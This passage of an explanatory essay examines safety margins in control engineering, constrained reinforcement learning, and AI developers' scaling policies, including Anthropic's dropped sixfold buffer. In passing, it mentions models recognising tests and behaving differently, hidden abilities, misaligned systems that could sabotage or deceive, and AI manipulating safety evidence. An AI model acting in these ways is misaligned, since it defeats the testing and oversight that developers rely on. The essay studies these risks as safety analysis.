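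Doyle proved this with a machine described by only two variables. The controller is designed for commands with a strength, or gain, of 1. The machine becomes unstable if the true gain exceeds 1 by more than one divided by the product of two numbers. The first number grows with the weight engineers put on performance, and the second grows with the noise in the machine. If both are 100, a gain more than 0.01 per cent too high makes the machine unstable. Increasing them further can make the margin arbitrarily small.

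Doyle's example shows that a controller can be optimal for the expected machine and still have margins so small that it fails on a slightly different one. It does not show that such small margins are common. It also does not contradict Köhler and colleagues' theorem, because Doyle's controller has a fixed model and does not learn. Doyle concluded that engineers had to test the margins of each design.

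*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and two colleagues, 1983) is a more direct challenge to adaptive control. In the late 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable. Their proofs assumed that engineers knew certain facts about a machine's structure, which they could not know in practice because every physical machine has fast vibrations that the model leaves out. Rohrs and his colleagues simulated what would happen when these vibrations were present.

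In one simulation, an adaptive controller had to hold a machine's output at 2 while a regular disturbance of size 0.5 affected the measurements. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the system became unstable. With a disturbance of only 0.1 but a machine whose vibrations died away more slowly, the system took about the same time to become unstable.

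The drift came from the algorithm's learning rule, which adjusted each parameter by multiplying the error by another signal and adding up the results over time. A regular disturbance appears in both signals, and the product of two waves with the same frequency usually does not average out to zero, so the parameter keeps growing. Rohrs and colleagues found that making a persistent disturbance smaller would only delay the instability. Someone judging the machine by its recent performance would have seen little wrong until shortly before it became unstable.

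Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs. Their conclusion was somewhat softer in the 1985 journal version, which had the same title. They wrote that the algorithms were likely to be unstable if engineers used them exactly as published, but that researchers needed to find out how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theoretical ones. They added that sufficiently varied inputs might overcome some of the problems, although the controller might still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

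Set-membership methods avoid part of this problem. A disturbance within the assumed bound cannot push the estimate outside the range of values that fit the measurements. But if the model leaves out fast vibrations, their effect may exceed the bound, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues offer another solution for machines that follow a fixed linear equation and have a measurable state. They set a boundary that the adaptive parameters may not cross, and use the machine's known properties when a parameter reaches that boundary. The controller can learn freely inside the boundary, but what it learns does not move the boundary.

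The best-known accident involving adaptive control killed Michael Adams, the pilot of an X-15 rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. The plane's adaptive flight control system adjusted its own gain as conditions changed. After an electrical disturbance during the climb, the plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but the adaptive system then began to oscillate, which prevented it from reducing its gain as the air became denser. The plane broke up over California soon afterwards.

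The accident board attributed Adams's loss of control to a combination of distraction, misreading of an instrument and possible vertigo. The adaptive system contributed to the break-up, but the record does not support blaming it for the whole accident. The system also predated the stability proofs of the 1970s, so the crash is not evidence against modern methods. The crash does show that an adaptive controller may stop adapting correctly in the kind of emergency where the pilot most needs it.

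### Does the theorem apply to AI training?

A spring has the same stiffness before and after a controller measures it, so each measurement adds to what the controller has already learned. But when a developer tests a checkpoint, some of what it learns is out of date by the next round of tests, because training has changed the model.

The trolley's margin also has to cover how much θ may have changed since it was measured. Suppose a measurement puts θ at 0.8, give or take 0.02. If the engineers leave the motor alone, the margin is 0.44 metres. If they modify the motor after measuring, in a way that could raise or lower θ by up to 0.1, the margin has to be 1.48 metres. If the change could be as large as 0.2, it has to be 2.31 metres.

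The theorem best fits a model that has finished training and whose tools do not change. Its developer can reduce the part of the margin that covers measurement error by repeating and improving the tests. In the earlier numerical example, that part was only 2.33 of the 7.33 points. Another 4 points covered growth, which better testing does not slow.

Supporters of narrower margins could reply that the developer should try to learn the rate of growth. Suppose itknows at first only that a model gains between 0.5 and 2 points a month. To cover four months of growth, it needs a margin of 8 points. If several rounds of tests then show that the rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 points, a margin of 4.4 points is enough. This argument is good as long as the rate is stable.

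However, developers look for training methods that raise the rate. If a new method raised it to 2.5 points a month, the model would gain 10 points in four months, which is more than twice the reduced allowance and also more than the original 8 points. Köhler and colleagues can allow for changing parameters because they assume a known limit on how fast the parameters change, but AI developers have no proven limit on how quickly a model's abilities can grow.

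The theorem also assumes a known bound on how far a disturbance can distort a measurement. Under-elicitation violates this assumption because testers do not know how much ability they have failed to bring out. The trolley with the unexpectedly large bumps had the same problem. It looked weaker than it was, so the controller narrowed a margin that should have stayed wide.

Informative measurements are also harder to get for AI systems. Ordinary use of a chatbot may reveal little about whether it could help someone make a weapon, just as the controller in Parsi and colleagues' simulation learned little about an input that it hardly used. A developer has to test for such abilities deliberately. Evaluation awareness can distort even those tests, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. An engineer measuring a spring's stiffness doesn't have this problem.

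Finally, the trolley's engineers know where the wall is, but a developer has only estimated its capability threshold. Testing the model more accurately does little to improve that estimate.

For AI, the theorem supports narrowing only the part of the margin that covers measurement error, and only for the model the developer has tested. Once training resumes, the developer should widen the margin again to allow for growth, as Köhler and colleagues' controller does when its parameters can change. If the developer can pause training during the tests, the model will at least not change before the results arrive.

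A developer could also adapt a check from set-membership identification by writing down, before each round of tests, the range in which it expects the next score to fall. If it predicted a score between 58 and 62 and the model scored 67, at least one of its assumptions about growth or measurement would be wrong. The developer should then return to its original, wider margin, and widen it further if the model turned out to be improving faster than that margin allowed for.

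## Should limits start strict or start loose during reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, so its behaviour changes throughout training. This makes it a closer match to AI development than a trolley or spring with fixed properties. Developers use reinforcement learning to train robots and to improve language models after their first round of training.

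Some researchers start reinforcement learning with strict safety limits and relax them during training, while others start with loose limits and tighten them. Experiments support a strict start if accidents during training do real damage, and a loose start if only the finished system matters. However, one method with a loose start also reduced accidents during training.

### How a safety budget works

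The learner, called an agent, tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a cost when it does something unsafe, such as one point for each moment a robot spends in a hazardous area. The aim is to find the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

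E is the expected value, or average, over many attempts, called episodes. The limit d is the safety budget. A robot with a budget of 25 is allowed to spend more time in the hazard than one with a budget of 10, so a larger budget means a narrower safety margin.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that limiting the average cost does not make each episode safe. A robot that incurs a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth still meets an average limit of 25. Some researchers therefore require every episode to stay within the limit, which is harder to achieve.

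Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting a penalty, λ(C − d), from the reward, where C is the cost and d is the budget. They raise λ while the agent is over budget. The right penalty is hard to choose in advance. In the experiments in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents often broke the limits when a fixed penalty was too low and couldn't learn the task when it was too high. With a penalty that adjusted during training, a simulated running robot broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes.

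### Starting strict

The best-developed strict-first method is Simmer, which Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. It has two parts. The first tracks how much of its safety budget the agent has used during the episode and tells it how much remains. Suppose two routes to a goal cross inside a hazard. A robot that has used 5 of its 25 points can take the slower way out, but one that has used 20 may not have enough left. Without the remaining budget as an input, both robots would see the same situation and choose the same route.

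The second part is a schedule that raises the budget from a strict starting value to its target. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suggested that the agent could learn quickly which actions were extremely unsafe, and then receive more freedom. Leaving out some smoothing, one version of Simmer updates the budget after each round of training as follows:

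new d = d + K₁e + K₂(sum of recent e)

Here the error e is the scheduled budget minus the cost the agent incurred. K₁ and K₂ determine how strongly the budget responds, and a cap limits the change in any one round. Suppose the current and scheduled budgets are both 15, the agent incurs a cost of 21, and its recent errors add up to −40. With K₁ = 0.01 and K₂ = 0.005, which Sootla and colleagues used in one experiment, the budget falls by 0.26 to 14.74. If the agent stays well below the scheduled budget, its budget rises. Another version, Q Simmer, learns by trial and error when to move the budget up or down.

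In the first test, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright and incurred a cost if the pendulum passed through an unsafe region on one side. Every episode had to stay within the budget. Both versions of Simmer greatly reduced the number of episodes that exceeded it, compared with the same algorithm without a schedule, but neither prevented an initial burst of violations. When the budget applied only to the average cost, telling the agent its remaining budget alone prevented almost all violations, so the schedule had little left to improve.

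The researchers also tested Simmer in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and compared the results with those of an established algorithm that used a fixed budget.

| Robot and task | Final reward, Simmer | Final reward, fixed budget | Cost per 1,000 training steps, Simmer | Cost per 1,000 training steps, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
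| Point, reach a goal | 25.2 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| Point, press a button | 10.4 | 10.5 | 18.3 | 25.6 |
| Point, push an object | 10.3 | 10.5 | 17.7 | 22.8 |
| Car, reach a goal | 24.0 | 27.5 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| Car, press a button | 1.9 | 1.1 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| Car, push an object | 8.0 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 20.1 |

Simmer reduced the safety cost during training by 22 to 30 per cent. The reward was similar in most tasks, though it fell by 13 per cent when the car had to reach a goal. The finished policies were no safer overall, since Simmer's final safety cost was slightly higher than the other algorithm's in four of the six tasks.

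Most of the reduction in training cost may reflect the smaller budgets early in training. The budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5, which is close to Simmer's training cost in five of the tasks. The agent seems to have used roughly what each stage allowed. A comparison with a fixed budget of 17.5 would show whether starting strict also taught the agent safer habits.

Simmer also needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. The method assumes that the agent can do the task even with the strictest budget, which is not always true. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same limit of 20 to six simulated tasks. Four algorithms learned to make robots run or walk but earned almost no reward for pushing an object or pressing a button.

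The effect of a strict limit also depends on the algorithm. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands learned to play the piano with limits on the power they used. One algorithm played less accurately under the two strictest of four limits, while another had its lowest average accuracy under the loosest limit.

### Starting loose

Supporters of a loose start argue that an agent may learn a poor solution if strict limits prevent it from exploring. For example, a robot that avoids every hazard from the beginning may learn a long detour and never find a short, safe gap between two obstacles.

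Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a method of this kind in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*. It gives the agent an extra budget that shrinks to almost nothing by the end of training. In unsafe situations, the extra budget is proportional to the following factor:

α(1 − β)/(1 − α)

The value of α starts near 1 and falls towards 0 during training. While the agent is within its original budget, β is 1, so the factor is zero. As the agent exceeds that budget, β falls towards 0. If β is 0.5, the factor is 4.5 when α is 0.9, but only about 0.06 when α is 0.1. The extra term loosens the limit for a policy moving away from unsafe actions and tightens it for one moving towards them.

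Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, including a drone that had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe region. The method earned more reward than most of the algorithms they compared it with. Early in training, the drone's safety costs were almost as high as those of an algorithm with no safety limit, but they gradually fell to the limit. When the researchers removed the extra budget in two of the tasks, the agent earned much less reward but had slightly lower costs.

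Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, used a simpler schedule:

d′ = (η − (η − 1) · min(e_max, e_p)/e_max) · d

Here d′ is the current budget, d is the final budget, e_p is the number of training rounds completed, e_max is the number of rounds over which the budget shrinks, and η sets how loose the budget is at the start. Zhang and Guo set d to 25, η to 2 and e_max to 50, so the budget was 50 at the start, 37.5 after 25 rounds, and 25 from round 50 onwards. The loose period took up 1.5 million of the 10 million training steps.

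The researchers tested the schedule by removing it in two tasks, with three training runs for each version. In the easier task, the agent without the schedule earned much less reward early in training. In the harder task, which had more hazards, it earned significantly less reward and its results varied more. Removing the schedule mainly affected reward and had little effect on costs.

Zhang and Guo start loose partly because the component that predicts their agent's future costs is inaccurate early in training. They narrow the margin because a false alarm would discourage the agent from exploring somewhere safe, whereas an engineer would usually widen it when measurements are poor. Their choice makes sense in a simulation, where a missed hazard harms nobody. In the earlier formula for the acceptable chance of acting too late, p = E/(E + L), a very small loss L makes almost any chance acceptable.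 With a real drone over a crowd, L would be large and the same reasoning would favour a strict start.

### Safe training or a safe result?

The two camps have partly different goals. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes methods that keep the agent safe during training from methods that allow violations during training but produce a policy that respects the limits. Simmer is mainly the first kind of method, while Xu and colleagues and Zhang and Guo aim for the second.

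Final results can hide this difference. In one task in *CRAX* (2026), a collection of tests for safe reinforcement learning, a simulated humanoid had to stay within a speed limit. Every algorithm met its safety budget at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

However, a loose start does not always mean more violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a counterexample. Its method uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unknown disturbances and corrects for them. The target starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the final budget. If an untrained agent has a steady cost of 75 and the final budget is 25, then at one of the tested speeds the target would be about 62 after 10 updates, 35 after 30 and 27 after 50.

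Tightening the budget gradually can help because the penalty for exceeding it adjusts slowly. If the algorithm enforces the final budget immediately, the penalty keeps growing while the agent is over budget and may still be too high after the agent complies. The penalty then falls too far, the agent exceeds the budget again, and the cycle repeats. Gradual tightening reduces these swings.

The researchers tested this by removing the moving target in a task where a simulated racing car had to reach a goal. The share of training episodes that exceeded the final budget rose from 33 to 65 per cent, and the average cost rose from 21 to 36. When they kept the target but lowered it two and a half times as fast, 63 per cent of episodes exceeded the budget. Results varied considerably between runs. Over five runs, an average of 47 per cent of episodes exceeded the budget with the complete method, compared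 with 72 per cent with a standard method.

The extra safety sometimes reduced performance. With one algorithm, a simulated hopping robot exceeded its budget in 0.9 per cent of episodes instead of 39 per cent, but its reward fell by 25 per cent.

These results suggest that a limit gives little protection if the agent cannot yet meet it. An untrained agent with a cost of 75 will break a budget of 25 under any schedule, and enforcing that budget abruptly may prolong the violations. A strict start can prevent more harm when the agent already has a safe way to act, such as standing still.

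Gradual changes may also be better than sudden ones, whether the limits tighten or loosen. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a recovery system that intervened during training, and compared several schedules for one of the system's settings. The robot fell about 1,060 times on average when the setting changed steadily and about 5,800 times when it changed in four jumps. It fell more than 30,000 times when the setting stayed constant.

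### Tightening limits when change is too fast

The schedules discussed so far depend on the stage of training or on the costs the agent has already incurred. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes tightening limits when the agent's surroundings are about to change faster than it can safely adapt. For example, a self-driving car might need stricter limits as it enters heavy traffic, even if it has driven well on an empty road.

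The method forecasts how much conditions will change over a short period and calls this amount A. It then compares A with C, a measure of the largest changes from which the agent has recovered in the past. Recovery means that violations stayed below a chosen level for a set time after the change. The ratio and the resulting limit are:

ρ = A/(C + ε)

τ = τ₀ − λ · max(0, ρ − 1)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The limit τ is the highest predicted risk allowed for any action, τ₀ is its normal value, and λ determines how quickly it tightens. If C is 2 and A is 1.5, ρ is 0.75 and the limit stays the same. If A is 3, ρ is 1.5. With a normal limit of 0.5 and a λ of 0.2, the limit falls to 0.4.

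Tomashevskiy uses this signal in a shield that replaces any action above the limit with the least risky permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted. The learning process can also use it to subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions when ρ is above 1.

The test used a simulated car merging onto a motorway, with 10 training runs of 20,000 steps for each version. At every step, the traffic conditions had a 50 per cent chance of changing. The table gives the percentage of steps with a safety violation. The highest rate is the highest percentage over any 1,000 consecutive steps.

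| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Highest rate | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.90 | 8.40 | 6.98 |
| Penalty only | 5.60 | 4.15 | 5.98 |
| Shield only | 5.10 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Shield and penalty | 4.40 | 5.35 | 4.02 |

The combined version reduced violations soon after a change by 36 per cent, but the difference between it and the shield alone on this measure was small compared with the uncertainty in the results. The shield alone did better on the other two measures.

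The test does not measure how the car recovers from a single change, because conditions changed at about half of all steps and each 1,000-step period therefore contained roughly 500 changes. This may explain why the car with no adjustment had almost the same violation rate in the early and late periods. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that other changes may occur within these periods. Tomashevskiy also does not report how well the car completed its task, so the safer versions might have driven too cautiously to be useful.

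The calculation of C also has a weakness, because it includes only the changes from which the agent recovered. Suppose an agent faces 100 changes of a similar size and recovers from 10. Only the 10 recoveries count towards C, so the method could treat another change of that size as safe. A developer could avoid this by choosing the largest size of change from which the agent had recovered at least, say, 99 per cent of the time.

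The ratio could still be useful outside driving. An AI developer could divide the growth in ability it expects before its next round of tests by the fastest growth its safeguards have kept up with. If it expected 6 points and its safeguards had kept up with 4, the ratio would be 1.5 and the developer would widen the margin. Tomashevskiy's experiment does not test this use, because the change there came from the traffic, not from growth in the agent's ability.

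### What small simulations can show about large models

In simulations, researchers can repeat the same training run with different schedules and count every violation. This can reveal problems that may also affect larger systems, such as a penalty that responds too slowly or a final score that doesn't reflect unsafe behavior during training.

The simulator also signals exactly when the agent has broken a rule. Developers of language models have no such signal for most harms. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment in which a language model learned to be helpful while keeping its expected harmfulness below a limit. A second model estimated how harmful each answer was. If that model missed half of the harm, a measured harm of 20 would mean a true harm of 40, and the language model could exceed a limit of 25 without anyone noticing. The language model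 was also tiny by current standards, with about 70 million parameters.

A developer can measure some other costs exactly. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) shortens the written reasoning of language models by starting with a loose budget and lowering it as performance improves. The cost is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, which a computer can count. Success with this kind of budget is weak evidence that a developer could enforce a limit on deception or dangerous advice.

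The choice between a strict and a loose start also depends on where the model trains. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer inside a closed training system, the developer can discard it before anybody reads it, so a loose start may be reasonable. A coding agent that trains with access to real customer accounts could do damage on its first day, so the developer should start with tight permissions or move the early training to a test copy of the accounts.

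The success of loose-first schedules does not justify letting a model pass a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. Those schedules adjust a safety budget, which limits what a system does, and a simulated robot that enters a hazard can start again in the next episode. A capability threshold concerns what a model is able to do, and a model that gains a dangerous ability usually keeps it. Someone could steal or misuse the model before the developer tightens its limits.

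## What margins do developers' policies and the EU code require?

A developer that wants to act before a model reaches a capability threshold has to decide how far below the threshold to start. Anthropic once set that distance at a sixfold increase in effective compute, but withdrew the figure after about a year because its tests could not measure a buffer that precisely. Google DeepMind and OpenAI use early warnings without stating how early they come. The European Union's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to have a safety margin, but lets them choose its size.

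### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The company placed its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic committed to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place.

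The company aimed to set its triggers a factor of 6 in effective compute below the abilities that concerned it, and to test after every fourfold increase, even during a training run. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger and its successor has four times the effective compute by the next test. That leaves a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) to cover growth during the tests, errors in the results and later improvements to the model.

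How much time a factor of 1.5 allows depends on the speed of the run. Suppose the previous model used 1 unit of effective compute and just missed the trigger, so the capability threshold lies at 6 units. The new run will use 8 units over 100 days at a steady pace. It reaches 4 units on day 50, when the developer tests it, and 6 units on day 75. That leaves 25 days to finish testing and stop the run. With twice as many chips, the developer would have less than two weeks.

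The table shows the same run under different rules.

| Buffer | Tests every | First test | Threshold reached | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 4x | Day 50 | Day 75 | 25 |
| 6x | 2x | Day 25 | Day 75 | 50 |
| 12x | 4x | Day 50 | Not in this run | At least 50 |

The lower rows show the kind of stricter rules Anthropic thought higher safety levels might warrant. It gave testing at every doubling of effective compute as an example, but did not say how much more conservative the buffer might be, so the 12x figure is only an illustration. In this example, a developer that tests twice as often gets twice as long to respond without moving its trigger.

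The policy also covered cases where the buffer was too wide. If a model passed the trigger and the necessary safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had triggered more than sixfold too early and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk, it would build new tests and revise the policy before resuming training. The board of directors had to approve such revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

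If the investigation showed that the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and senior staff would consider deleting them. Under these rules, the company could narrow a margin only after it had stopped training and produced evidence for the change.

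### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic's October 2024 version of the policy kept the fourfold interval for effective compute, but allowed six months instead of three of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques to build up before a full round of tests. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods. It also removed the sixfold buffer, writing that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it needed.

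Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy suggests that the buffer was never as exact as it looked. The company said that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The latest round finished three days late, which the company said allowed better elicitation. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

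The reasons for dropping the number are fairly good. A buffer that nobody can measure may give false confidence, and rushed tests are more likely to miss abilities. But the longer interval allows more improvement between tests. According to a footnote in the new policy, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after the main training run were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, the equivalent increase would be a factor of about 1.32 in three months and 1.73 in six.

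If these gains multiply with a fourfold increase in training compute, the combined increase is 5.3-fold on the three-month schedule and 6.9-fold on the six-month one. The old buffer of 6 would have covered the first, with almost no room for measurement error, but not the second. Anthropic lengthened the interval, which increased the growth a margin needed to cover, at the same time as it stopped specifying the margin.

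The change drew criticism at once. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, considered six months acceptable at the time, but not once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. Stein-Perlman argued that developers should then test the final model before release instead of relying on a result from several months earlier. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that testing just before release causes delays and gives companies a reason to rush the tests.

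Stein-Perlman also noted that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, without defining the word. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, it could miss the six-month date and still follow the policy. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did require full tests at least every six months. Another participant thought Anthropic clearly intended this but agreed that the text did not quite require it.

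The same discussion raised the more basic question of whether Anthropic's trigger was below its threshold at all. The employee explained that staff sometimes called the dangerous ability the "red line" and the trigger a "yellow line", the test score past which they could no longer rule out that ability. For autonomy, the red line was success on more than half of a broad class of tasks, and the yellow line used five tasks that appeared to come from the same class. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of five random ones half the time. A commenter suggested that the test might still have been conservative, because it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten attempts.

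Others objected to how much the new policy left to judgement. A critic in the thread *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the policy now defined practically nothing in advance. The critic said employees would design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model.

### A margin without a number

The new policy still had a margin, but it came from putting the burden of proof on Anthropic. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving it. If the company could not do so, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold. Anthropic also included some "headroom" in case somebody stole the model, or improved it through one of the company's own fine-tuning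 products, in the months after testing.

On the earlier 0-to-100 scale, with a threshold of 80, a model might score 70. If the testers believe its true ability could be 12 points higher, they cannot rule out 82, and the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. If they are confident the error is no more than 5 points, the developer can carry on. Under a rule like this, the margin automatically narrows as the tests improve. But the rule depends on testers knowing how wrong they might be. If they wrongly believe their error is at most 5 points, the margin will be too narrow and nothing in the policy will show it.

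Several smaller provisions in Anthropic's policy also added to the safety margin. When a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. To rule out dangerous abilities in AI research, the company could first use an easier test, which checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It also aimed to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month after a model became notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested.

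The burden of proof affected Anthropic's decision to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In cases like this, it put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

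The ambiguity may have protected people by making Anthropic act early. But the company had also hoped its thresholds would persuade governments and other developers to act, and "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for that.

### Risk reports and strong arguments

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The new version no longer lists the safeguards that future safety levels would require, because Anthropic had come to consider that approach too rigid. It has a table that describes, for each capability threshold, the "strong argument" for safety that a developer should be able to make. Anthropic presented the most demanding of these standards as recommendations for the whole industry and did not commit to meeting them alone, partly because competitors might not meet them.

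The policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In them, it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

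Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer has a numerical buffer, and the sixfold figure appears only in its list of past changes. None of the numbers still in the policy is a distance below a threshold. For example, the threshold for automated AI research can be met if progress doubles in speed and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, so it could act on a forecast. The margin would then be the time between the forecast and the doubling, and its size would depend on how good the forecast was.

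The policy requires more evidence as the danger grows, rather than specifying a distance. The threshold for misaligned systems, which might act against their developer's intentions, applies as soon as they could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage. At that stage, a simple argument that the system lacks the necessary abilities may be enough. As sabotage becomes harder to rule out, a developer will probably also need safeguards and evidence that the system does not tend to deceive people. Once AI can automate AI research, the policy recommends very high standards of evidence, because AI systems may have produced or manipulated much of that evidence.

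This approach can take into account information that a fixed ratio leaves out, such as how well the safeguards work. But people may disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is strong, while a sixfold buffer can be shown to be too small. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty, writing that developers might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its preferred solution is for third parties to judge the arguments.

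Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Their first reaction was negative, but they became more positive after studying the details. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's justification, and they value the new reports. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

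Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected some people to be upset. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, although it had been easy to get the impression that they were binding. This also applied to the sixfold buffer, which lasted 13 months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows why some reserve is still necessary. It lists several limitations of its analysis: models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often, and their relevant abilities might change suddenly as they grow. The last is especially important because Anthropic argued in 2024 that the lack of a measured buffer posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. That argument no longer holds if abilities can jump, and Anthropic had itself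 said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). No formula in its policy called for the pause, but since April the policy had stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause without being required to. A pause in general release gives the company more time to prepare safeguards against misuse by customers. It does less about theft or sabotage because it does not by itself stop training or internal use.

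Anthropic may also try to control how fast abilities grow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a company roadmap from October, which suggests that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development. In the earlier formula for the margin, slowing development would reduce the growth rate g instead of widening the margin.

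### Early warnings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has also moved from numbers to general terms. In the May 2024 first version of its framework, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised tests that would give an "adequate safety buffer" before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. Compute growth between tests would alone have used up a sixfold buffer, so an adequate buffer would have had to be larger than Anthropic's.

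Google DeepMind's 2026 framework relies on its alert thresholds, which the company can adjust if progress speeds up. This is sound because it ties the safety margin to the rate of progress. But the framework does not state the margin's size, so outsiders cannot tell when it has become inadequate.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a stricter interval than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. The second version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates to 15 April 2025, mainly links testing to releases, covering new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover.

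In that version, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicator thresholds", scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can then follow up with slower, more detailed tests. The word "may" implies a margin, because the score is meant to prompt action before there is proof, but the framework does not specify how far below the capability threshold an indicator should be.

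OpenAI's margin also depends on the threshold. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. For a High model, the time between the end of training and release is therefore part of the margin against misuse by the public, but not against misuse inside the company, which can begin before release.

These policies mostly measure distance in capability. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed spacing safety levels so that each would represent 100 times the risk of the one below. In the earlier example, where risk doubled with every 5 points of capability, this would put the levels about 33 points apart. A margin of 7.33 points would take up less than a quarter of that gap.

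Wide spacing between levels gives a developer more time to prepare for the next one and makes a model less likely to pass two levels in a single jump in ability. But spacing alone does not provide a safety margin, because a model just below the next level could pose almost 100 times the risk of one that had just entered the current level, and both would have the same safeguards. A developer would have to design the safeguards for the most dangerous model that the level allowed, or add intermediate steps.

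### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with "systemic risk" (the most advanced general-purpose models and those with a comparable impact). Signatories must define risk tiers, judge whether the risks from their models are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed.

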